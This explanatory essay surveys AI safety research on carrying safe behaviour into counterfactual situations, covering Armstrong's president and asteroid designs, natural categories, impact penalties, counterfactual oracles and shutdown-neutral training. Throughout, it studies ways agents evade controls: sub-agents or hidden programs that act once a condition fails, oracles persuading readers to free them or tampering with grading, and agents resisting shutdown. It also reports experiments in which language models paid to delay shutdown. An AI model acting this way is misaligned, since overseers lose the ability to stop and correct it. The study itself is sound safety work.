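Armstrong listed six answers that don't work. The simplest is that niceness will carry over by itself, so there is no problem. Suppose the vice president would start a nuclear war on taking office but is otherwise harmless. A nice AI might then follow the rule "launch a coup if the vice president becomes president". If A happens, this rule and "launch a coup on 2 April" lead to the same action, so an AI that is nice under A could be following either. If the president lives, the first rule does nothing and the second overthrows the government for no reason. A reader suggested having the program check whether the president was alive before any coup. Armstrong replied that this would fix only the one case the programmers had thought of.

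Forbidding the AI to consider A doesn't help either, because it can use news reports or other signs of the president's death. Making the AI believe in A whatever the evidence also fails. Such an AI has to believe in a conspiracy to hide the death, and in a more powerful one each time it investigates and finds nothing. If it sees proof that no conspiracy could fake, it starts to doubt the laws of physics. Its behaviour may be nice for a world of vast conspiracies and different physics, but the real world isn't like that. The agent in *JFK was not assassinated* assumed a single undetectable miracle and otherwise behaved normally, so a false belief may change an agent's behaviour too much or too little.

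Daniel Dewey suggested a design in which the AI keeps accurate models of the world, but a program changes "the president is alive" to "the president is dead" just before each prediction. This small edit to the data may greatly change the world they describe. If the president's death makes nuclear war inevitable, the AI acts in a peaceful world as if it were in a ruined one. Armstrong imagined the AI at a flower show, where it hears that roses grow badly in southern Quebec. It concludes that it should write to the Third God-Emperor of America about false harvest reports from a Quebec protectorate, although neither the emperor nor the protectorate exists.

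The two designs fail differently in Paris, which the war would have destroyed. An AI that believes in A concludes that the intact city is an elaborate fake. Dewey's AI can see that an army barracks is still standing, but it starts digging where the rubble would be to find out what is left of the building.

### Restricting what decisions depend on

A more promising answer uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its causes. The variable A is at the top, and below it are variables that the president's death could influence, such as "warmongering president", "nuclear war" and "flower show". The AI may base its decisions on the lower variables but never on A.

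The argument that this is safe is quite persuasive. The president's death matters to everyone else only through its effects, and the lower variables describe those effects. If A happens, the AI responds nicely to each combination of them. It has to respond the same way to the same combination if A doesn't happen, so its response should be just as nice. The design also deals with the coup, because the AI launches one only if a warmonger is in office.

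This approach fails because an AI can decide not only to move a chair, but also to build a second AI that finds out whether the president died and does one thing if so and another if not. Armstrong called the two actions "blah" and "shmer". If blah is nice and shmer isn't, the second AI has all the dangers that the restriction was meant to remove from the first.

The flaw is easier to see with the decision rule written as a function. Let Z stand for all the permitted variables and let

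decision = π(Z).

The restriction controls what goes into π, but π(Z) could be "build the second AI" for every value of Z. The first AI's decision then wouldn't depend on anything, including A. Even banning every input wouldn't rule this decision out, because an AI with no information about the world could still make it.

The argument for safety wrongly assumes that A affects people only through the lower variables. This may have been true before the first AI acted, but the second AI adds an arrow to the diagram from A directly to its own behaviour. Suppose the vice president resigns in March and a peaceful successor takes the post, so that every permitted variable has the same value whether or not the president dies. The first AI makes the same decision in both cases, but the results differ because the second AI does blah in one and shmer in the other.

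Organisations have the same difficulty with rules about information. A company might forbid its managers to see job applicants' ages, and a manager might then hire a recruitment agency that looks up every applicant's age and rejects anyone over 50. The manager has kept to the rule, because the choice of agency doesn't depend on any applicant's age.

A stricter rule that forbids the AI to build other AIs would not be enough, because a technician or an insurance contract can respond to A just as well, as Alice's options in the asteroid example show. A rule against any decision whose results depend on A would cover all of these, but it would also forbid almost everything else, even sending a letter to the president, which has different results if the president is dead.

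### Restricting what the AI values

Armstrong's last failed answer applies the restriction to the AI's values. Its utility function may refer to nuclear war and other lower variables, but not to A. This is an improvement because the second AI's behaviour now counts in both worlds. If the first AI's utility function treats nuclear war as bad, a war counts as bad whoever starts it and whether or not the president is alive.

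The remaining weakness is in how the variables are defined. Let G be "nuclear war if A, peace otherwise", and suppose the AI wants G to be false. If the president dies (A), the AI tries to prevent a war. If the president lives, G is false only when there is a war, so the AI tries to start one. Its utility function refers to G and never to A, yet its behaviour in the two worlds is as different as blah and shmer.

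Armstrong proposes fixing this by allowing only natural categories, meaning variables with no hidden reference to A, which would permit "nuclear war" and exclude G. People can see the difference at once, but the designers need a test that an AI can apply to any variable.

### Why "grue" is hard to exclude

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had posed a similar problem about colours. For some chosen future date, an object is "grue" if people observe it before that date and it is green, or if they don't observe it before then and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. If the green pattern continues, the first emerald found after the date will be green, but if the grue pattern continues, it will be blue.

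*Goodman’s new riddle of induction* explains why we can't dismiss "grue" just because it is defined using two colours and a date. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed in time and green if not. Green can then be defined as grue if observed in time and bleen if not, which is exactly as complicated. Someone who had grown up with grue and bleen would think "green" was the artificial word. One reply is that people can generalise reliably only from natural properties, but that leaves the question of which properties are natural.

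*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies the puzzle to AI. It defines "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training but fails when people start to use the AI, training the AI to be safe also trains it to be saferous. The president example has the same form, with A as the condition.

Armstrong answers in *green emeralds grue diamonds* that a category is natural only relative to a particular world and the evidence people can find there. He invents a planet called Chiron Beta Prime, where several green suns are always in the sky and one blue sun rises and sets. Emeralds there are always green and sapphires are always blue. Diamonds glow green when only the green suns are up and blue when the blue sun joins them, so they are grue. The inhabitants consider grue an ordinary property, though they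 find bleen ridiculous. They can detect grue by testing how hard a stone is, without knowing the time or seeing the stone's colour.

On Earth, people can learn an object's colour by looking at it in a lit basement, and they can learn the time from a clock. Someone would have to be in very odd circumstances to be fairly sure that an object was currently grue while having no idea of either its colour or the time. Armstrong bases his test on this. Evidence about a natural category may also be evidence about A, but it is possible to learn about each separately.

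### A test based on shifting odds

Let Z be a variable that is either true or false, and let E be the evidence that the AI might find. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* tells the AI to choose variables that make this quantity as small as possible:

The quantity is the variance of the log odds ratio between A and Z given E, where the log odds ratio is log [ P(A and Z | E) · P(not-A and not-Z | E) / ( P(A and not-Z | E) · P(not-A and Z | E) ) ].

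The fraction inside the brackets is an odds ratio, the odds of Z if A happens divided by the odds of Z if A doesn't happen. The variance measures how much the logarithm of this ratio changes as different evidence comes in. If it never changes, the variance is zero and Z is perfectly natural.

An invented example shows how the test separates "nuclear war" from G. Suppose the AI initially assigns probability 0.2 to the president dying and war, 0.2 to the president dying and peace, 0.1 to the president living and war, and 0.5 to the president living and peace. The odds of war are 1 to 1 if the president dies and 1 to 5 if the president lives, so the odds ratio for war is 5. The AI might then hear a rumour of the president's death, which is four times as likely if the president has died, or an air-raid siren, which is ten times as likely if there is a war.

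| Evidence | Odds ratio for "nuclear war" | Odds ratio for G ("war if A, peace otherwise") |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | 0.2 |
| A rumour that the president has died | 5 | 0.2 |
| An air-raid siren | 5 | 20 |

The siren makes war more likely in both worlds, so the ratio for war stays at 5. But it makes G more likely if the president is dead and less likely if the president is alive, so the ratio for G rises by a factor of 100. A natural category doesn't have to be independent of A. War is much more likely if the president dies, but war passes the test because the strength of that connection never changes. Swapping A and not-A doesn't change the result, so designers can use the same test to extend niceness in either direction.

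No real variable would have zero variance. Armstrong pointed out that someone will write down a sentence such as "either the object is green and the sun hasn't set, or both of those statements are false", and anyone who gives that sentence any credence has evidence linking colour to time. The condition can therefore only require low variance, and Armstrong found no principled way to decide how low.

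A low average can also hide a rare exception. A variable that means "nuclear war" in all but one case in a million, and G in that one case, would have a tiny variance. Armstrong therefore added the condition that designers shouldn't be able to lower a variable's score by replacing part of it with something more natural. He was confident in the idea but not in his formal definition.

The dependence on evidence could also let a powerful AI change which category is natural. *Green emeralds grue diamonds* warns that the AI could hide everything in boxes, smash the clocks and install bleen detectors everywhere. It would then be easy to learn that an object was bleen and hard to learn that it was blue, so bleen would become the natural category. For the asteroid design, Armstrong suggested that E could be a random sampling of space at the moment when both AIs start up, a theoretical calculation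 that the AIs couldn't affect physically.

### Limiting how much the probabilities can differ

Natural categories would be enough for an AI that behaved nicely in every possible situation. Because a real AI may misbehave in situations that are rare under A but common otherwise, *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* adds a limit. For every combination of values a₁, a₂ and so on that the chosen variables could have,

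1/100 ≤ P(Z₁ = a₁, Z₂ = a₂, … | A) / P(Z₁ = a₁, Z₂ = a₂, … | not-A) ≤ 100.

If the combinations in which the AI misbehaves have a total probability of one in a million under A, their total probability when A fails is at most one in 10,000.

Because the limit applies to whole combinations of variables, small differences multiply. If fifty independent variables were each 10 per cent more likely to be true under A, the combination in which all fifty are true would be about 117 times as likely under A (1.1⁵⁰), which exceeds the limit.

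A variable could still pass by mixing a part that is sensitive to A with one that isn't. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing another robot if A happens and a 90 per cent chance if it doesn't. The ratio is 900,000, far outside the limit. But if the chance of rain is 50 per cent either way, "it is raining or there is another robot" has a probability of about 50 per cent if A happens and 95 per cent if it doesn't, so it passes easily. Armstrong therefore banned any variable that splits into natural parts whose probabilities change more than its own does depending on whether A happens.

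### The robot that meets the other robot

Armstrong applied all this to the version of the asteroid design in which Alice writes a robot's goals and has to keep the robot's impact low only if Bob is off (event A). Alice now also has to express the robot's utility function in variables that pass every test.

Bob is in fact almost certainly on, so Alice's robot will meet Bob's. That meeting is so improbable under A that "there is another robot" can't be one of the permitted variables. The robot's goals therefore can't include a special response to the meeting, and it should stay careful and aim the laser as planned.

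The robot can still learn from what it sees. When it meets Bob's robot, it has good reason to think that a correct x-coordinate will help to save the Earth, which is a large impact. A commenter argued that this put low impact and aiming in direct conflict, and that the robot should refuse to aim if the low-impact motive really carried over. Armstrong agreed that one of his sentences was wrong and removed it. He described the whole construction as an attempt to extend both motives to a case where they are in tension.

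He eased the tension by making the rescue less dramatic. In this version, the asteroid might miss anyway and the laser isn't perfectly effective, so aiming correctly cuts the odds of a collision by a factor of about 10. That is well within the limit of 100, so "the asteroid hits the Earth" can be a permitted variable and the change is compatible with the low-impact motive. This works only if the laser's effect stays within the limit. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 positions on each axis, adding Bob's coordinate to Alice's makes the Earth's survival 1,000 times as likely, so the limit would exclude survival from the robot's values.

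Armstrong thought two of the possible failures were harmless. Alice might find no robot that satisfied the restrictions and do nothing, or it might evade the attempt to increase its impact and remain an ordinary low-impact AI that achieves little. The dangerous failure is leaving a variable unsplit when it should have been split, because the robot's behaviour when Bob is on is then undefined.

### A goal that contains a program

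A commenter found a more troubling route around the restrictions. Alice can't tell the robot to act one way if A happens and another if it doesn't, because that goal refers to A. But she could give it the goal "create a program with source code S", where S is a fixed string. The robot can achieve this equally well whether or not A happens, and the goal doesn't seem to split into parts. Yet that program could check for A and cause havoc if A fails. The restriction on decisions also didn't control what was inside the things the AI chose to make.

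Armstrong replied that this goal isn't natural after all. Suppose that S is a superintelligent AI that starts a nuclear war if and only if Bob is on, and that the chance of war would otherwise be one in a thousand. A war then multiplies the odds that the robot created S by 1,000 if Bob is on and leaves them unchanged if Bob is off. The odds ratio changes by a factor of 1,000, so the test would reject the goal.

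This answer needs broader evidence than Armstrong proposed. A sample of space taken at the moment the AIs start up can't contain a war that S starts afterwards. If E includes later events, the test can detect S, but an AI could also arrange those events to make its favourite categories look natural.

The commenter then pointed out that the reply's test would also reject "output the correct coordinate", because the laser destroying the asteroid would be evidence of a correct coordinate only if Bob was on. A miss is a better example, since a hit requires Alice's x-coordinate to be right even if Bob was off and the hit was lucky, which makes it equally good evidence either way. With 1,000 positions on each axis, a miss proves almost nothing about Alice's coordinate if Bob was off, but proves that it was wrong if Bob's was right.

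Armstrong accepted the objection. He wrote that the AI couldn't use "the laser hits the asteroid", but could use "the asteroid hits the Earth", whose probability changes by a factor of only 10. The same limit forbids the robot to create S if S makes a war more than 100 times as likely, and otherwise allows it. (Armstrong's comment has this the other way round, apparently by mistake.) The test for hidden references to A had become a cap on how much the robot could change the probability of important events.

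Armstrong acknowledged that a cap of 100 isn't safe for nuclear war. If the chance of a war were 0.5 per cent with Bob off, the cap would allow it to reach 50 per cent with Bob on. He considered using a series of AIs that would each slightly raise the probability of the desired event, but didn't know how to stop them from raising the probability of a war too.

His revised proposal lowers the limit to 2, which would keep the chance of war below 1 per cent in the same example. The rescue itself changes the odds by a factor of 10, so he made an exception for it. Let M be the event that someone announces, a week later, that the asteroid has missed. The new limit compares only worlds where M happens:

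1/2 ≤ P(Z₁ = a₁, … | A, M) / P(Z₁ = a₁, … | not-A, M) ≤ 2.

The Earth survives in all of these worlds, so its survival no longer counts as a difference between them, but a war in only one group of worlds would.

Taken literally, this brings the original flaw back. The limit now applies only if M happens, so it doesn't cover a program that waits for the announcement and starts a war if none comes. Designers could add a second limit for worlds without an announcement, but they would have to do the same for every other effect they wanted to exempt. They would also have to know in advance which large effects they wanted, and low-impact designs were meant to work so that designers wouldn't have to list effects one by one.

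Armstrong wrote that he wasn't sure the repair was sound, and he invited criticism. He later added a note saying that the post was unclear and needed rewriting.

### Value generalisation

Armstrong (2026) returns to the question under a different name in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, proposing research on AIs that can extend human values to situations their training didn't cover. He divides the task into recognising that a situation is new in a way that matters for values, choosing which features of it to consider, and reaching a good decision that the AI can then criticise and improve.

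*Value generalisation theory of change*, an earlier part of the same argument, discusses low-impact AIs and indifference to shutdown as attempts to solve one part of the safety problem separately. It concludes that they work, but only narrowly. For example, an indifferent AI has no reason to keep its sub-agents stoppable, and it might melt down the off button to make a commemorative coin. The general reason it gives for such failures is that people design a safety method around a typical scenario, and the method stops working when the assumptions behind that scenario fail.

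This continues the president problem, since the aim is still to carry good behaviour into new circumstances without defining it completely. The method is different, and neither post uses the odds ratio or the limit on probabilities. The 2015 repair tries to make Alice's robot indifferent to seeing Bob's robot, while an AI that generalised values would notice that something had changed and work out what to do. In the asteroid case, it would also need to do more than stop and ask for help whenever its assumption failed, because Bob is almost always on and the laser would never fire.

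The new approach has only limited results so far. Armstrong describes a test in which every training picture of a tank was taken on a cloudy day, so "tank" and "dark picture" fitted the examples equally well. An algorithm called ACE separated the two. He adds that an ordinary image classifier could probably do the same with enough pictures, in which case it wouldn't have generalised at all. Separating two simple features is much easier than ruling out a variable such as G, which agrees with the intended variable in every world where A happens.

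More training under A can't settle whether safe behaviour will carry over when A is false. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent trained in an environment that fits two goals may learn the wrong one, and nobody watching it there could tell which it had learned. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) replaces a single training objective with a collection of specific requirements. It shows how independent evaluation can give rigorous evidence that a system meets the kinds of requirement in the collection, but does not establish when success will extend to requirements the system has never encountered.

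Alice's designers know which event they left out, so they could add requirements for the case where Bob is on. But if those requirements allow an impact large enough to save the Earth, the designers need another way to rule out a war.

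## Objectives and output limits that could remove the loophole

The most direct way to rule out a war is to have the agent's objective count it whether or not A happens. The loophole depends on an objective that leaves some outcomes out, an agent that can build something to detect A, an artifact that can do what the agent wouldn't, and the agent having no other reason to hold back. Designers only have to remove one of these, either by changing what the agent values or by limiting what it can output.

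### Counting the penalty in every world

In the worked example with Alice's robots, switching isn't worthwhile when the impact penalty applies in every world. Alice then has no use for a detector, and designers don't need a test for natural categories.

But Alice also stops helping, because saving the Earth is itself a large impact, which the worked example left out. Suppose the rescue adds 10 to the penalty R. The rescue happens 99 per cent of the time, so the careful robot scores 0.6 − 9.9 = −9.3. Alice therefore does nothing, which scores 0.

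Designers might try a lighter penalty for the worlds where A fails. Suppose they multiply the penalty by w in those worlds, and an expansive robot adds another 10 to R on top of the rescue.

| What Alice does | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Builds the careful robot | 0.6 − 9.9w |
| Builds the switching robot | 0.996 − 19.8w |

Alice builds the careful robot if w is between 0.04 and about 0.06, builds the switching robot if w is lower, and does nothing if w is higher. The designers would have to find this narrow range without knowing the numbers. Even if they found it, the penalty would not stop Alice from building a less destructive switching robot. If that robot gained the same 0.396 but added only 5 to R, Alice would prefer it to the careful robot at any w below 0.08. A penalty small enough to allow the rescue of a planet would therefore fail to prevent many smaller harms.

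### Penalties that a sub-agent can get around

Counting every world doesn't help if the penalty measures the wrong thing. Armstrong returned to this problem in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which combines a series of his earlier posts. One penalty he criticised was attainable utility preservation, which is based on the agent's own abilities. Designers give the agent a set of side goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing at that step. Seizing a power station would make an agent better at almost everything, so it would incur a large penalty.

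An agent can get around a penalty on changes to its abilities by delegating. Suppose an agent, Alice, needs 50 steps to take over a factory, and each step changes its abilities by 0.2. If Alice does the work itself, the total penalty is 10. Alice could instead spend one step building a robot to take over the factory and then do nothing for the other 49. The penalty compares what Alice does with doing nothing, so it is zero for those 49 steps.

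Building the robot is still an action, and the penalty for it could be based on everything the robot would go on to do. A commenter suggested choosing side goals that would make this penalty unavoidable. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that the penalty would also have to exceed the one for not building the robot, and that a robot has very fine control over what its maker can achieve. *Appendix*, a companion post, similarly argues that a powerful sub-agent has many ways to fix its maker's expected rewards and keep the penalty very low. For example, the robot could take over the factory and restrict Alice's access to it until Alice could achieve exactly as much as before.

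Armstrong also thought the commenter's suggestion required a general definition of a sub-agent, which he suspected was impossible. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the penalty would only need to recognise the state of the world before the robot existed.

Sub-agents could neutralise every type of penalty Armstrong examined when the penalty compared each action with doing nothing at that step. When the comparison was with having done nothing from the start, sub-agents could still mostly neutralise a penalty on gains in the agent's own power, but not one on the state of the world. Alice's original penalty is of this last, safer kind, because it compares the state of the world with what it would have been if Alice had stayed off.

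### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

Alice's robot is useful to her because it does its job in the worlds that count. Another approach is to ensure that nothing the agent produces can have any effect in those worlds. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In this design, mentioned earlier, an automated system rewards accuracy only if the operators never see the answer. The assumed event A is that a random device erases the answer, which it does only occasionally.

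Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent and that some answer would persuade people to set it free, which would earn it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer, but their design, the counterfactual oracle, has no reason to, because its run is already over by the time anyone reads the answer.

The reward also gives the oracle a reason to be accurate. Suppose the question is about a number F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers o. If the automated system deducts the square of the error, then

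expected reward = −P(A)·E[(F − o)² | A].

When A happens, nobody reads the prediction o, so o can't affect F. The best answer is therefore E[F | A], the average value of F in worlds where A happens.

In a sense the answer is itself a triggered artifact, because it influences people only if the device doesn't erase it. Alice can choose a robot's behaviour separately for each case, but the oracle must give the same number in both, and accuracy under A determines that number. The oracle is scored only when the answer is erased, and nobody can then build anything from it, so including a design for a machine earns no reward.

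This protection covers only the parts of an answer that affect the score. If people asked for a profit forecast and a written explanation but scored only the forecast, the oracle could put anything in the explanation, including a program for its readers to run.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the oracle has to predict a situation that never occurs.

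*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) explains the original design in terms of machine learning. An erasure means a random process has picked the current question as a training example after the model has answered it. A model that can't predict this choice can't behave well only during training, the way a sleeper agent does.

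### What the oracle's answers leave out

The main drawback is that the answers describe a world in which nobody has read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 fictional companies. When an answer was erased, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors saw the prediction, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have made 6, and that the oracle predicted would make 6, made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

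The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased answers. Its error fell to zero on those answers but not on the ones that investors saw. Even a perfect oracle of this kind would underestimate the real profit by 30 per cent of the company's original profit. A published prediction would come true only if it were 1.75 times the original profit, or 10.5 in this example. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the oracle to avoid such predictions, which can help cause what they predict.

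The method also restricts the questions people can ask. An oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment works will be useful only if people test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. More frequent erasures let the oracle learn faster, but people then have to do without an answer more often.

### When there is more than one oracle

When an oracle's answer is erased, people will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first can anticipate this and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. To get the prediction they want, people would need both oracles to assume that both answers are erased.

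In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe how the problem can arise even if nobody repeats a question. Two AI companies each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's.

The formula from the 26 companies shows where this can lead if investors respond in the same way to either oracle. Suppose again that a company would make 6 without any prediction. If the first oracle predicts 6, the second should predict 7.8. The first should then predict 8.88, the second 9.53, and so on towards 10.5, which is the self-confirming prediction that each oracle would have avoided on its own.

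The effect can be much worse when several predictions would confirm themselves. For example, a bank might be sure to survive unless depositors read that it will fail. A single counterfactual oracle predicts that the bank will survive. Two oracles can both predict failure, and each prediction is correct given the other, so accuracy under A no longer determines a single answer.

The companies could avoid this by sharing one random device that erases both answers at once. Separate devices that each erase one answer in 100 would erase both answers only once in 10,000 questions. But competitors may not want to coordinate. Rubi and Johannes also point out that rephrased or related questions to the same oracle can leak information in a similar way. They conclude that the oracle would have to assume a world in which oracles can't exist, and they don't know how to train one to do that.

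A comment on *Oracle paper* suggests that an oracle might reason that if it asks for release in a message, other oracles like it have probably done the same, and somebody may already be coming to free it. Suppose freedom is worth 1, an honest answer scores 0.9 if erased, and erasures happen once in a hundred questions. An honest answer is then worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the oracle would prefer the message if choosing it raised its estimate of the chance of release by more than 0.9 percentage points. An oracle that treated its own choice as an intervention wouldn't reason this way, because its choice can't cause what other oracles did earlier.

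### When the oracle cares about later questions

The design also assumes that the oracle maximizes only the score of its current answer. Suppose it also maximizes its scores on the next 100 questions, each with the same 0.01 chance of erasure. It could then give an answer that would score 0.5 less if erased, but that would persuade readers to ask easier questions, on which it would score 0.1 more each. The worse answer lowers its expected score by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, while the easier questions raise it by 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.099, about 20 times as much. The oracle might also give its readers a program that made their lives more predictable, which would bring the loophole back.

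Researchers disagreed about whether training would produce an oracle that cares only about the current question. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined a training method that scrambled a model's parameters whenever it got a question wrong. The surviving models would be those that arranged to succeed on later questions too. The commenter later accepted that this doesn't apply to gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a model to reduce its error on the current question. Evan Hubinger thought gradient descent might still produce models that plan across questions, if such models are simpler. Wei Dai doubted this, because training would keep weakening any tendency that made the current answer worse. Rubi and Johannes consider it plausible that oracles will care only about the current question by default, but they know of no way to make this more likely.

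Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection, that a clever oracle might find a way to tamper with the grading because it takes place on a real machine. Wei Dai came to think that a safe oracle would have to act as if it had no influence over the correct answer even when it did, which seemed an unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

### Limiting the length of the answer

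Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. People always read its answer, so it may still influence events, but a "yes" or "no" can't contain a program.

The same limit would stop Alice from building a robot. If Alice could send only one of 1,000 x-coordinates, its output would carry about ten bits, too few to specify a detector or a second behaviour. This is the original laser design, in which each AI just sends a number. That design can save the Earth only because the difficult part of the problem has a very short answer. Designers who wanted a robot that could cope with surprises would have to give up the limit.

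Combining short answers can also be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers and two oracles that supply five bits each. Every five-bit message may be safe alone, but the oracles could each supply half of a harmful ten-bit answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding the first oracle's answer before running the second. This isn't possible in Alice and Bob's design, since nobody can test an x-coordinate without the matching y-coordinate. But Bob is absent from the worlds that count for Alice, which removes the usual reason to collude.

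### Preferences between runs of the same length

For a shutdown button, the assumed event is about how long the agent runs. Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start to its shutdown. In this proposal, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Such an agent would always choose to make $5 in ten steps over $3 in ten steps, but would choose at random between $3 in ten steps and $500 in 20 steps.

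An agent rarely picks the length of its run directly, but its actions make some lengths more likely and others less. Thornley assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, a customer who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream a wheel selects won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel.

Together with the proposed preferences, this leads to a result called neutrality. Compare two options that could both lead to the same set of lengths. If one is better for some length and at least as good for all the others, the agent chooses it, however the options affect the chance of each length. Thornley's example is an agent that wants paperclips:

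| Option | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average would resist. A neutral agent allows the shutdown, because resisting costs one paperclip at either length.

With some further conditions, the agent chooses the option with the highest value of

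w₁·E[u | length 1] + w₂·E[u | length 2] + …,

where the weights w don't depend on what the agent does. Early and late shutdowns both count, so the objective no longer ignores the case where people press the button. Causal indifference also uses fixed weights, but it supposes that something outside sets the button, whereas Thornley's agent conditions on the length.

Conditioning creates an exception in which the agent may have a reason to resist shutdown. If it resists and survives, it may take this as a sign that it is powerful and can make many more paperclips. Resisting then looks better conditional on a longer run, and neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley expects the agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In one example, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 10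 to 10.01 per cent.

### Successors that outlast a shutdown

Neutrality gives much weaker protection against successors. Suppose the agent can write a program that stays idle until the agent shuts down and then makes 50 paperclips, but writing it means making one fewer paperclip before shutdown. In Thornley's examples, only paperclips made before shutdown count, so the program leaves the agent one paperclip worse off no matter when shutdown happens, and a neutral agent won't write it. An agent that also counted later paperclips would gain 49 no matter when shutdown happened, so neutrality would require it to write the program. If training runs end at shutdown, developers can't tell from them which of these two goals the agent has learned.

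In the construction example from *Corrigibility*, leaving out the stop control saves 1 unit. A neutral agent has no reason to give up that saving if it makes the outcome better at some lengths and worse at none, so the agent builds machines that people can't stop, just as an agent with utility indifference does.

A reply in the comments on *Towards Shutdownable Agents* accepts that preferences of this kind give no guarantee against sub-agents, but offers two reasons for optimism. One is that an agent can easily copy itself, and its copies will be neutral too. To make a capable successor that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train one, and it might fail to give it the right goals. This is a good argument about successors as sophisticated as the agent, but construction machinery and a program that waits for a shutdown can be much simpler.

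The other reason is that a neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid shutdown by hiding its sub-agents, so people will probably notice them. Alice, by contrast, would give up as much as 0.396 to disguise a trigger. But a neutral agent might have another reason to hide a program. If it counts paperclips made after its shutdown, and people would delete the program if they found it, hiding the program means more paperclips at every length.

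### The cost of ignoring how long a run will last

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this training sacrifices too much performance. In its example, an agent collects coins in a grid for two steps, or for five if it moves onto a button. An agent with Thornley's preferences presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. If the longer run yielded 100 coins and the shorter run one, the agent would average 50.5 coins when it could have had 100. The paper compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he'd be better off not paying whether or not he is jailed, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

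Thornley expects agents in real use to face uncertain lengths, so they wouldn't choose at random like this. They could also still make long-term investments. But Thornley gives an example in which ignoring the chance of each length is costly:

| Option | Money if shut down early | Money if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 99% | $100 |
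| Steal | $2 | $102 | 1% | $3 |

A neutral agent steals because stealing brings in one more dollar whether it runs for a shorter or longer time. Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. Shutdown and retraining work on the agent, but not on any unstoppable machine it has already built.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a training method called DReST in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* and tested it on simple agents in small grids. An agent plays the same game many times without remembering earlier rounds, and gets less reward each time it repeats a game length. Its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible in a game of that length.

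*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks that collect coins and to language models. On new grids, the coin collectors, trained with two standard algorithms, collected 74 per cent of the coins available for the run length they had chosen, compared with 67 and 64 per cent for conventionally trained agents. This measure leaves out the coins an agent misses by choosing a shorter run, so it doesn't address the objection about lost performance.

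The language models had to choose between deliverables of different quality and different shutdown times. After training, they varied the shutdown time much more than before and still nearly always chose the better deliverable. A harder test offered them a way to delay shutdown that would lower their scores. In one example, a model summarising a legal case had a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown and a score of 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one and a score of 9. It could spend time on a script that raised the chance of a late shutdown to 75 per cent but lowered both scores by 2. The script would raise the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse to write it.

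The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how often the models paid to delay shutdown, in this test and in a second one where the average gain was small:

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
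| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST moved every model in the right direction, but a fully neutral model would have rates of zero throughout. On the main test, all four models still accepted a loss to delay shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more. More random answers can't explain the whole effect, because randomness alone would push the rates towards 50 per cent and two of the rates fell below that. The models also still changed the shutdown time at least 94 per cent of the time when doing so improved their scores at given lengths.

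An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported a stronger effect on two smaller models. In one, the average probability of paying to delay shutdown fell from 62 to 30 per cent. Cullen and colleagues then found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their results, so they repeated the experiments with larger models, randomised the order and let the models reason before answering.

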